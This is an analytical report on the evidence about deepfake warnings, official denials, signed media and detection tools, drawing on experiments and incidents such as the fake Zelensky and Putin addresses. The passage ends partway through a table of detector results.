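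A watermark is a measurable signal that the generator is designed to add, rather than a flaw, so it can survive any improvement in realism. Atkinson used a watermark to identify a fake picture of a burning American base in Erbil. Detectors lack this protection against greater realism, and Liang and colleagues found that the clips that fooled people were also difficult for software.

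## Does warning people beforehand help?

Prebunking is based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight off the real one later. Prebunking first warns people that somebody may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to be on guard. It then shows them a weak example of the deception and explains how it works, so that they know what to guard against.

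Many warnings about deepfakes leave out the example. They also differ in what they cover:

- A specific warning is about one expected fake, such as the Ukrainian government's warning in March 2022 about a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering.
- A technique warning is about a method that manipulators use repeatedly, such as presenting old footage as new.
- A general warning is about deepfakes as such. The Slovak police issued one about AI-made recordings on the day the fake conversation about rigging the vote appeared.

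A label on a specific video is closer to a rebuttal than to an advance warning, because someone has to identify the video first. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* found that such a label can make viewers more likely to think the video is fake.

### Discernment or suspicion?

People who catch more fakes after a warning may have become better at telling fakes from real clips, or they may be calling more things fake. Xue and colleagues used a score called d′ to separate the two. It is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes that viewers call fake and F is the share of real clips that they call fake. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1.

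In an invented example, viewers call 60% of the fakes and 10% of the real clips fake before a warning, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. After the warning, they call 75% of the fakes and 25% of the real clips fake, so d′ is 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. They catch more fakes but are worse at telling fakes from real clips. If d′ had stayed at 1.53 while they called 25% of the real clips fake, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. The percentage of correct answers doesn't reflect this decline, because if half the clips are fake, it is 75% both times.

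False alarms matter more when most of what people see is real. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how often viewers are right when they call a clip fake:

P(fake | called fake) = Hπ / (Hπ + F(1 − π))

Here π is the probability, before anyone watches a clip, that it is fake. If one clip in ten is fake, the viewers in the example are right 40% of the time before the warning and 25% of the time after it.

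### General warnings

General warnings seem mostly to make people suspicious. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes two online experiments run in 2020. In the first, almost 1,400 Americans watched a fictional politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of an actor, and half a face-swapped deepfake of it. Above the video, some participants in each group also read a warning that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

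Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. People could not tell the two versions apart without the warning, and the warning did not help them.

The second experiment used only real footage, a clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose, an unusual position in his party. The warning raised the share of viewers who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered by 14 percentage points the share who later agreed that he had ever supported access to abortion, so it left viewers worse informed about his record.

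The warning in these experiments was alarming and appeared directly above the clip. People usually hear about deepfakes from the news, perhaps weeks before they see a suspicious video, and the effect may fade in the meantime. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other kinds of information about deepfakes may not do the same damage.

A milder warning weakened people's belief in what a video showed, whether the video was fake or real. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. Some first read, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", followed by a short explanation of the term. The warning did not significantly change whether they thought the video was fake. But on a scale from −3 to +3, it lowered their belief in the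 official's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 when the video was a deepfake, and from 2.18 to 1.49 when it was real.

The drop was twice as large for the deepfake, which might be a sign of discernment, but with only about 40 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The small groups may also explain why the warning had no measurable effect on belief that the video was fake, unlike the warnings in the 2020 experiments. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using generic warnings. Their experiment alone is weak evidence for such a firm rule, but the much larger experiments by Ternovski and colleagues also support it.

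Telling people that a fake is definitely present does not seem to help much either. Lewis and colleagues showed British participants five clips of Tom Cruise. Without a warning, people who saw a deepfake among the clips were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real ones (33% against 34%). They told another group beforehand that at least one of the five was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of that group picked out just the deepfake, and 45% chose more than one clip.

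These figures look worse than they are. A person who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time. The words "at least one" also encouraged people to choose several. The experiment cannot show how much of the suspicion came from the warning, because no unwarned group answered the same question.

### What people called fake in 2022

People also doubted real footage outside the laboratory. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Ukraine, Putin or Zelensky. They analysed 1,231 of these after removing duplicates, bare news links and non-English tweets, among others.

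Much of the misinformation identified in the study consisted of people calling real media deepfakes. People did this in 60 tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. A frequent target was a real video of Putin in which a glitch made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding. In another 85 tweets, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage of the war.

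Ukraine's own publicity may have added a little to people's doubts about footage from the war. Its government had posted a computer-generated video of Paris under bombardment to show Europeans what war would be like for them. In 15 tweets, people reacted to this kind of material by doubting other footage from Ukraine. Twomey and colleagues recommend that governments and other bodies that depend on public trust keep deepfakes out of their messages, even educational ones.

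The tweets do not show that warnings caused the suspicion. Some users believed the whole war was staged and would probably have distrusted the footage anyway. But the busiest day in the sample came before the Zelensky video, and that day's tweets were largely spam and news about American and Ukrainian warnings. People were therefore hearing a lot about deepfakes before they had seen a prominent one from the war.

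The sample also contains only English, German and French tweets, so it cannot show how Ukrainians or Russians reacted. And the search for "deepfake" missed people who believed the Zelensky video, since they would have had no reason to use the word. The counts of 60 false accusations and 11 correct ones therefore don't measure the public's error rate.

### Lessons in spotting fakes

Training gives people something to check, which a warning alone does not. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson. They recruited 1,200 Americans and kept 1,112 after checking the quality of their answers. Each person judged 15 still images, ten of them AI-generated, and returned two weeks later to judge 15 new ones.

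One lesson was a list of common errors, such as extra fingers, unnaturally smooth skin, unreadable text and wrong reflections. A second added an example picture of each error. In a third, people looked for the errors in a timed exercise. A fourth gave people practice with feedback but no tips, and a fifth was a paragraph on how image generators work. The table gives the results, with d′ calculated from each group's averages.

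| Lesson | AI images called fake | Real images called fake | d′ at once | d′ after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 1.35 |
| Tips with example pictures | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| Timed game | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| How generators work | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 1.25 |

Both sets of tips significantly increased the share of AI images that people caught. They also raised d′, so people got better at telling AI images from real ones rather than just becoming more suspicious. People who saw the example pictures caught 74% of the AI images, compared with 69% for written tips alone, but that gap overstates the benefit of the pictures because this group also rejected more real images and its d′ was only slightly higher. Differences this small between group averages may not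 be meaningful.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but all their results on this point were inconclusive. For the tips with pictures, the data are consistent with anything from a slight gain in accuracy on real images to a loss of about nine percentage points.

The gains had faded two weeks later, when no group caught significantly more AI images than the people who had received no lesson. The groups that had seen tips were still about five points ahead, and roughly three in ten participants had dropped out, so the follow-up could have missed a small lasting benefit. The tips with pictures had also made people less willing to share images they had recognised as fake, but that effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

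Even a lesson that people remember can go out of date, as the advice to check fingers has. The lesson's example pictures came mostly from DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, so someone would have to keep updating the lesson and people would have to keep retaking it.

Other experiments have also had encouraging results, though in some it is unclear whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, 297 people watched either an unrelated video or one that warned them about deepfakes and dissected a weakened example. They then classified ten videos as real or fake. Those who had seen the inoculation video were better at recognising deepfakes by about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But greater suspicion would also lead people to identify more deepfakes, so the result on real videos matters just as much.

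*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) compared a written warning, a game about identifying deepfakes and no preparation. Zhang wrote in The Conversation that participants then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Both the warning and the game made the deepfake less credible to participants and increased their intention to debunk deepfakes. Because everyone saw a deepfake, the experiment cannot show whether the preparation would also have made them doubt a real speech.

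The effects of more thorough training may last longer. *When fakes feel real* cites a study in which it produced lasting improvements in telling AI images from real ones, and another in which even brief training helped. Such training may be useful for picture editors and fact-checkers, whose employers can require it, but most people who saw the Burj Khalifa video probably wouldn't take a course.

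### Warnings about techniques

A technique warning does not have to mention visual flaws, so better generators do not make it obsolete. But most research on these warnings is about news headlines, and even there researchers disagree about whether they improve discernment.

Much of the argument concerns Bad News, a browser game designed to help players recognise misinformation. The largest earlier study listed in *Re-examining the bad news game* had about 14,000 players and no control group. Players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.17 standard deviations, while their tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.40. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the available data and found that, in all but two cases, players became more suspicious without becoming more discerning. A new test with Indian headlines also found no improvement in discernment.

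Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier re-analysis, which covered only eight studies.

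Researchers still dispute whether warning people beforehand helps. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more skeptical overall but no better at telling true information from false. It found that only financial incentives improved discernment without also increasing skepticism, but these can't practically be offered to every social media user.

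The two analyses combined different sets of experiments and used different statistical models, so the choice of studies may explain much of the conflict. It is probably safest to expect a well-made technique warning to improve discernment slightly, with some risk of extra suspicion. These analyses do not show whether that improvement carries over from headlines to war footage.

The evidence on how long technique warnings last is more encouraging. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a short inoculation video on Instagram. People who had seen it were 21 percentage points better at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the benefit lasted five months. The study was more realistic than most experiments because it took place in people's ordinary feeds, but it rests on only 806 quiz answers.

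Reminders seem to help. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five experiments with 11,759 people, in which a follow-up about ten days after the first message extended its effect. In a long war, warnings about manipulation techniques should therefore probably be repeated.

### Warnings about one expected fake

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether specific warnings help. No published experiment seems to have warned people about a particular expected deepfake and then shown it to them. The closest evidence comes from the Twitter study, in which Twomey and colleagues found 36 tweets that treated news of the Zelensky deepfake as something expected. They connect these tweets with Ukraine's warnings. So the warning did reach some people abroad, and they remembered it two weeks later. But 36 tweets are about 3% of the sample, and none of them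 shows that the writer would otherwise have believed the video.

The case for specific warnings therefore rests mostly on reasoning, though that reasoning is fairly strong. If fakes became so realistic that viewers could not tell them from real clips, H would equal F, d′ would be zero, and the formula that Lewis and colleagues use would reduce to π. The chance that viewers were right to call a clip fake would then depend only on how likely it was to be fake before they watched it. A specific warning changes viewers' estimate of that likelihood. Ukrainians who had heard that a fake surrender was coming had a reason to doubt the video even if the head had fitted the body.

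A general warning also makes people expect more fakes, but it applies to every clip they see, including real ones. A specific warning could make people doubt only one kind of real footage, so the evidence against general warnings does not count much against specific ones. If Zelensky really had surrendered, some Ukrainians might have refused to believe it. A dishonest politician could also exploit specific warnings by predicting a "deepfake" when he expects a real recording of himself to leak.

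The obvious weakness of warnings is that somebody has to foresee the fake. A staged surrender by the president was easy to guess three weeks into an invasion, but nobody would have guessed that a fake would show the Rawalpindi cricket stadium in ruins. Twomey and colleagues also recommend considering how likely a fake is before warning people about it, since warnings about fakes that never appear may just add to general distrust.

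Elections are more predictable than wars. Before every election, an electoral commission could warn voters about false voting advice, like that in the New Hampshire robocall, and false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, like the one in the Irish video. It could also tell them where it would announce a real change. This warning would cover more than a prediction of one video, but it still wouldn't cast doubt on most political footage. It would not have covered the Slovak recording, because no commission could have listed every private conversation that a faker might invent.

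In wartime, officials can widen a warning in the same way, for example by telling people to expect fake videos of soldiers surrendering in a besieged town. But a wider warning also covers more real events. A warning about fake pictures of bombed landmarks and bases might have prepared people for the fake picture of the stadium in Rawalpindi, but it might also have led them to dismiss the authentic videos of Iran's attack on the American base in Bahrain.

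## Can a fast official denial undo a fake?

A quick official denial, like Zelensky's in March 2022, can keep people from acting on a fake, but it less reliably repairs the reputation of the person shown in it.

### What makes a channel official

Authentication gives an audience good reason to believe that a message comes from the institution or person it names. Officials can authenticate a message in several ways.

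| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A website or account that people already know | The message comes from the same place as earlier genuine ones | Hackers may take it over, and foreigners may never have heard of it |
| Verification by a platform | The platform vouches for the account's name | Standards differ, and some platforms sell badges to anyone who subscribes |
| A live appearance | The person is free to speak and knows about the day's events | An impostor can fake a video call |
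| A signed recording | The holder of a particular cryptographic key issued the file, and nobody has changed it since | Viewers need a tool that checks the signature |

A live appearance is most convincing when other people control the setting. Zelensky's video address to the US Congress had an audience that was expecting him, but the foreign fighters who met a fake Petro Poroshenko on Zoom had only the call itself as evidence of who he was.

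These methods show who is speaking but not whether the speaker is telling the truth. For example, Iranian state television's broadcasts were authentic during the weeks when it claimed that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35s.

### When a denial should change people's minds

A denial works only if the people who saw the fake hear it through a channel they recognise, before they act on the fake, and trust the speaker on the point in dispute. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 60% of a fake's viewers hear the denial, 80% of those hear it in time, and 70% of those believe it. The denial then protects about a third of the viewers (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). Probably few people in General Chaudhry's Indian audience heard the denial, because India had blocked many of the channels that would have carried his words.

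Trust on the point in dispute is different from general trust. It depends largely on whether the speaker would have issued the same denial if the video had been genuine. Bayes' rule expresses this:

odds that the video is fake, after the denial = odds before it × P(denial | fake) / P(denial | genuine)

A Ukrainian soldier in March 2022 might have thought the surrender video was as likely to be genuine as fake. If it was fake, Zelensky was almost certain to deny it, say with a probability of 95%. If he had really ordered a surrender, he was very unlikely to film himself an hour later refusing to surrender, say with a probability of 5%. The denial therefore raises the odds that the video is fake from even to 19 to 1, so the soldier should now be 95% sure that it is fake. But an army would probably deny a mass surrender at Pokrovsk whether or not it had happened. The two probabilities are then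 about equal, so the denial should hardly change anybody's mind.

The Russians who thought that Zelensky had ordered the surrender and then backtracked accepted that the denial came from him. In effect, they thought he was much more likely to be denying a genuine video than a fake one.

Fresh evidence is more useful than a bare denial for the same reason. Pakistan could have denied the destruction of the Rawalpindi stadium even if it had happened, but it could have shown live pictures of the stadium intact only if it had not.

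A fast denial may also introduce an obscure fake to people who would never have seen it. Nimmo advises exposing a story just before the press picks it up, to balance this risk against that of responding too late, but officials can rarely tell when that is.

### The fake Putin address of June 2023

On 5 June 2023, hackers put a fake emergency address by Vladimir Putin on Russian radio. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that stations in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, which border Ukraine, carried a voice like Putin's that was probably AI-generated. The voice claimed that Ukrainian forces had attacked the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions, asked residents to evacuate deeper into Russia, and declared a full mobilisation. Semafor says that a deepfake video also appeared on television, and that Putin seemed to warn that he would order a mobilisation later. Doak, of the fact-checking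 organisation Logically Facts, says the address went out on television channels and radio stations run by Mir, a public broadcaster based in Moscow.

The usual advice to rely on familiar channels would not have helped these listeners, because the fake came from one. Its message was also one that many Russians had feared since the early months of the war.

Officials issued the denial through other channels. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, told the state news agency TASS that Putin had given no such address and that hackers had broken into Mir radio and some other networks. The Manila Bulletin reported that he also told another state agency, RIA Novosti, that control had been restored. Belgorod's authorities called the message a deepfake meant to cause panic, while those in Voronezh told residents that there was "no cause for concern". Copies were still circulating on social media.

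Ukraine 24 had done something similar in 2022, when it used Facebook to disown messages that hackers had put on its news ticker. A broadcaster or government therefore needs a second channel that people already know and that hackers cannot reach through the first.

Peskov's denial should have been convincing even to Russians who distrusted the Kremlin. A government that had really ordered an evacuation and a mobilisation would need people to obey, so it would have no reason to deny the orders. The same Russians would have had much less reason to believe him if he had denied a military defeat. A government that few people trust can credibly deny fake orders, but not fake reports of defeat.

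The denial's effect is harder to judge because nobody seems to have measured how many people heard the address, believed it or started packing. Of the three regions that received the broadcast, the address listed only Belgorod as under attack. Even without the denial, listeners in Voronezh and Rostov could have checked for signs of an attack around them and waited for more news.

### Imitators, and governments that post fakes

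Imitators can pose as a news outlet without hacking it. The account behind the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly used the name RTÉ News AI and copied a newsreader. Singapore Law Watch's *Fighting deepfakes with content ‘nutrition labels’* describes scammers who similarly copied the logos and page layouts of *The Straits Times* and the broadcaster CNA, along with the bylines of well-known journalists. The real outlet can disown the copy, but people who saw only the copy may not visit the real site.

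Governments also make their own channels less reliable by posting fakes. Official accounts in Iran, Pakistan and the United States have posted the bloodied backpack, the video game clip and the praying troops. These governments may have regarded the material as illustration or tribute, but viewers can no longer assume that footage is real because it appears on an official account. It is reasonable to worry that people will also be less willing to believe the same account's denials, but none of these incidents shows whether they are.

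Some governments go further and run their own fact-checking units. The unit at India's Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, answered false claims during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. Such a unit can be a good source on things outsiders don't know, such as whether a ministry issued a document. But when it rejects a report of Indian losses, it speaks for one side in the conflict, and viewers would expect it to do so even if the report were true.

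A government unit's choice of what to check is as much of a problem as its verdicts. The unit has strong reason to rebut fakes that embarrass its own army but little reason to rebut those that flatter it. Chaudhry's faked admission flattered India, and Alt News, which is not part of the government, exposed it.

### Governments that sign what they publish

A signed recording would let anyone confirm that a government issued it, even if the copy came from a stranger. So far, governments have mostly planned such signing rather than done it. President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to develop standards and guidance so that Americans could easily tell that government communications were authentic, according to New America's *Byting Back*. In 2024 his adviser Ben Buchanan said that a scheme for signing White House videos was "in the works", but TechSpot's *White House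 seeks to cryptographically verify Biden videos to mitigate deepfake risks* gave no date for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In Canada, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025) offers organisations guidance, but not a working system, for keeping a verifiable record of what they publish online.

The American embassy in Guinea has a small working system for verifying images, but not videos. Since the end of April 2025, the embassy has attached signed Content Credentials to all the pictures of American officials it posts on social media. Digimarc's *Safeguarding Public Trust Thanks to C2PA and Digital Watermarks* (2025) explains that each picture also has an invisible watermark linking to those credentials, because Facebook, where many Guineans get their news, strips the signed data from uploads. A visible logo and web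 address direct people to a site where they can check the picture. The embassy presented the tool as a response to the arrival of many first-time internet users (U.S. Embassy Guinea, 2025).

Digimarc, which sells the watermark, calls the project a success. But it also says that nobody had detected a manipulated embassy image by May 2025, so the system had not been tested on the problem it was built for. Signatures on the embassy's own photographs also could not have refuted the fakes that alarmed the embassy. These included deepfake videos that showed the French ambassador and Guinean politicians in compromising situations, and a video with the false claim that American forces were training Guinean troops to attack civilians.

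A signature proves that a real recording is authentic, but fakes are usually unsigned, and so is nearly every genuine video. A missing signature is therefore suspicious only if a government signs everything and the public knows it. Even then, TechSpot points out, a president could leave an embarrassing video unsigned and disown it.

Digital signatures played no reported part in the Zelensky, Putin or Connolly denials, and they probably would not have changed much. Ukrainians recognised Zelensky's reply without one, and so did the Russians who rejected it. An ordinary car radio in Belgorod could not have checked a signature. Signatures might help more with a less familiar official, such as a regional governor announcing an evacuation, if local journalists checked the file before repeating the news.

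### What people still believe after a warning

A fake video may keep influencing people even after they accept that it is fake. Most experiments on this have used a warning or a fact-check, not a denial by the person shown, so they are indirect evidence about official denials.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used the video of John Carter, the fictional official who admits to taking a bribe in what looks like secretly filmed footage from a bar. Some participants read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" before they watched a deepfake version. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. The third experiment used a different deepfake, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating a burger.

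Participants rated the person's guilt and explained their answers. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | 53% of 75 people | 12% of 100 |
| 2 | 86% of 37 | 47% of 34 | 10% of 48 |
| 3 | 88% of 56 | 56% of 50 | Not tested |

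Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who had read the specific warning still relied on the deepfake, or about 53%. The warning clearly helped, since without it the figure was close to nine in ten. The guilt ratings in the second experiment allow a rough estimate of how much influence survived:

share of the influence that remained = (warned − control) / (unwarned − control) = (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.37

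So the warning removed a bit less than two-thirds of the deepfake's effect, though the groups were small.

Disbelief in the warnings cannot fully explain why the videos still influenced people. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 54% of them still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, half of the people who accepted the warning still used the video to conclude that the influencer was guilty.

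A stronger objection is that Carter is fictional, so some participants may have accepted his confession as true within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although none of the participants' written explanations suggested such confusion. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, and he never denied the charge. Ukrainians who saw the fake Zelensky video had years of other information about him and his own reply, so the experiments may overstate how much a fake of a famous person still influences viewers after a good denial.

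Among participants who agreed that the deepfake was fake, 62% in the first experiment and 80% in the third pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Only 42% and 20%, respectively, mentioned the warning. If people accept a warning partly because they can see flaws, it may persuade fewer of them as the flaws disappear. The warning's source could matter too. In these experiments it seemed to come from a social media platform, and Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing whether people would trust the police, a government or an independent fact-checker more.

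Two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, support the main result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, people read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning made them less inclined to blame him, but they still blamed him more than people who had not seen the witness. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so it was reasonable for participants to remain a little suspicious of the politician.

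One possible explanation is that people dislike gaps in a story. Once they discard the witness's account, they no longer know who was driving, so they keep using the only answer they have. If that is right, officials should say what did happen as well as what did not. Zelensky could do this easily because he was still in office and still fighting, but a politician accused of a secret bribe has no alternative event to describe.

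### Do fact-checks restore a reputation?

Two studies of fact-checks reached different conclusions. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and three colleagues followed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults through three surveys within a week in 2021. Americans saw either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch deepfake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to attack immigrants. Some participants then read a point-by-point fact-check.

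Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet they thought less of the politicians after watching. Opinions fell most among the politicians' supporters. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week anyway.

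In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, a study of 2,085 participants, Dan (2025) tested fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially worsened attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward the politician, whether they were made with AI or simple editing. Text-only fakes did no such damage. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

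The type of fake may explain the disagreement. If viewers of a scandal video dislike the politician because they believe the accusation, a fact-check can remove that reason. Most viewers of the Pelosi deepfake already doubted it, so a fact-check had little belief to correct. The damage must have come mainly from something else, perhaps the unpleasantness of seeing her say such things. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in their politicians, videos and fact-checks. If it is right, corrections work better against plausible accusations than against outrageous ones that few people believe.

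### Preventing an action

A denial does not have to convince people completely to stop them from acting. Let p be the probability that a person gives to a message being genuine, C the cost of acting on it if it is fake, and D the cost of ignoring it if it is genuine. Acting makes sense only when the expected cost of ignoring the message, pD, is greater than the expected cost of obeying it, (1 − p)C. Rearranged, that is:

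p > C / (C + D)

For a soldier, surrendering because of a fake order is disastrous, while waiting an hour to confirm a genuine one usually does little harm. If surrendering to a fake is nine times as harmful as delaying a genuine surrender, he should surrender only when he is more than 90% sure the order is real. A denial that lowers his confidence from 95% to 60% is therefore enough to stop him from surrendering, even though he still thinks the order is probably real.

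Unlike with a surrender order, wrongly ignoring an evacuation order does more harm than wrongly obeying one. A family in Belgorod that fled because of the fake Putin address would have lost a night's sleep and some petrol, but a family that ignored a real invasion might have died. If staying during a real invasion is nine times as bad as leaving for no reason, it makes sense to leave whenever the chance that the order is real is above 10%. A denial of a fake evacuation order therefore has to be much more convincing than a denial of a fake surrender. Few people do this arithmetic in a crisis, but they can easily see which mistake is worse.

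The speed of a denial matters more when people cannot undo what a fake led them to do. The stock market could recover from the fake picture of a bombed Pentagon, but a denial would have come too late for soldiers who had already surrendered because of a fake.

People can come to like a politician slightly less without being 90% sure that a clip is real, and Pelosi lost support even among people who doubted that she had said the words. Denials are also weaker evidence in these cases, because a politician who took a bribe will usually deny it as firmly as one who didn't. Waiting may do more good than another denial if the damage fades within days, as it did in the American and Dutch experiment. Šimečka could not wait, because Slovaks voted two days after the recording appeared.

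In a long war, an impression has time to fade, but propagandists also have time to renew it. American participants who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her, although the second viewing did not make the video more believable. Propagandists may therefore gain by recirculating a fake that everyone knows is false, as pro-Kremlin channels did when they kept talking about Zelensky's supposed surrender.

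## Can detection tools identify a fake in time?

Detection tools can be used even when there is nobody to issue a denial, as with the invented soldiers at Pokrovsk, and they can often examine a file within seconds. But in the incidents on record, they mostly confirmed that something was fake after it had spread. They are also far less accurate on the files people actually share than on standard tests.

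### How a detector learns

Developers train a detector on thousands of files they have labelled real or fake. The detector scores each file, and the training procedure compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the detector's settings to reduce errors. After many rounds, most fakes get high scores and most real files get low ones. The developers then choose a threshold above which the detector flags a file as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files.

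According to *LITE* (2026), early detectors of fake faces looked for flaws that people had chosen in advance, such as odd blinking and warped faces. Newer ones learn their own clues from the training files, though their design influences which clues they learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* One looks for the regular patterns that generators leave when they enlarge a small image to full size. Another focuses on fine detail, and a third on irregularities in the image's noise.

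Audio detectors look for traces left by speech generators, but these traces vary from one generator to another. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found that one type of detector had systematic trouble with voices from generators built on language models. Another type caught many of those voices but did worse on a different family of generators.

A synthetic scene may have no face or voice to examine. Some detectors therefore check individual frames as if they were photographs, while others look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next.

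A detector can learn to rely on any difference between the real and fake files it is trained on, even an accidental one. Liang and colleagues found an example in Skyra, an AI model other researchers had trained to recognise generated video. It caught 34% of one generator's clips when their lengths varied with those of the real footage, but 96% when nearly all of them lasted about five seconds. Skyra receives the time of each frame along with the picture, and in its training data, ending at exactly five seconds was associated with the label "fake". When the team replaced the times with frame numbers, Skyra's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real files cleared) fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. Guessing gives 50%.

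### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Social media platforms compress what people upload, which destroys some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. When Yang and colleagues tried existing detectors on material from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms, one detector's accuracy fell from 99% on its usual test to 69%. Liang and colleagues simulated how videos lose quality as people repost them. Models trained specifically to recognise AI video caught 46% of the fakes on average before the simulated reposting and 1.4% afterwards, when they classified almost everything as real.

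*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It found that extra compression or blurring barely changed most detectors' results. But the files it tested came from social media and had already lost much of their detail, so there was probably little left to remove.

Edits that leave most of a file real are sometimes harder to detect, but not always. In Yang and colleagues' tests, detection accuracy was about 80% for faces that software had animated to match a soundtrack, compared with 96% for faces animated to match another picture. They suggest that the soundtrack method leaves fewer traces because it changes less of the face. But face swaps that replaced only the face were easier to detect than those that regenerated the face and background together, perhaps because the replaced face doesn't match its surroundings.

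Fully generated clips can also be harder to detect when the generator starts from real material. The specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested caught 70% of one generator's clips made from a written description alone, but only 43% of those made from a real frame.

Detectors struggle with new generators because their training data goes out of date. Yang and colleagues calculate that 82% of existing datasets rely on forgery techniques more than three years old. Voice detectors have the same problem. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) notes that they are very accurate on known speech generators but often fail on unfamiliar ones. Retraining helps. The detectors that Yang and colleagues retrained on newer, messier material all generally did well on real social media files. But someone has to keep collecting new material and retraining the detectors.

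### Benchmark scores and circulating fakes

Benchmarks can make deepfake detection look nearly solved. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by a company that sells detection, cites an October 2026 ranking in which 13 voice detectors scored above 95%.

Detection tools score lower in tests on material that has circulated. An early test of this kind, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used fakes from 2024. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, report that three freely available models originally scored 61% to 69% on it and the best commercial product scored 82%. They raised one free model's accuracy to 81% by tuning it more carefully, so part of the original gap came from poor tuning.

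Lin and colleagues tested a wider range of tools on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, which also includes some real files that people had called fake. The table shows the best AUC in each group. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real file, so 50% is again no better than guessing.

| Type of tool | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, videos |
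|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 75% | 74% |
| Detectors from a US government programme | 57% | 66% |
| Commercial detectors | 96% | 78% |
| Chatbots and similar AI models | 97% | 85% |

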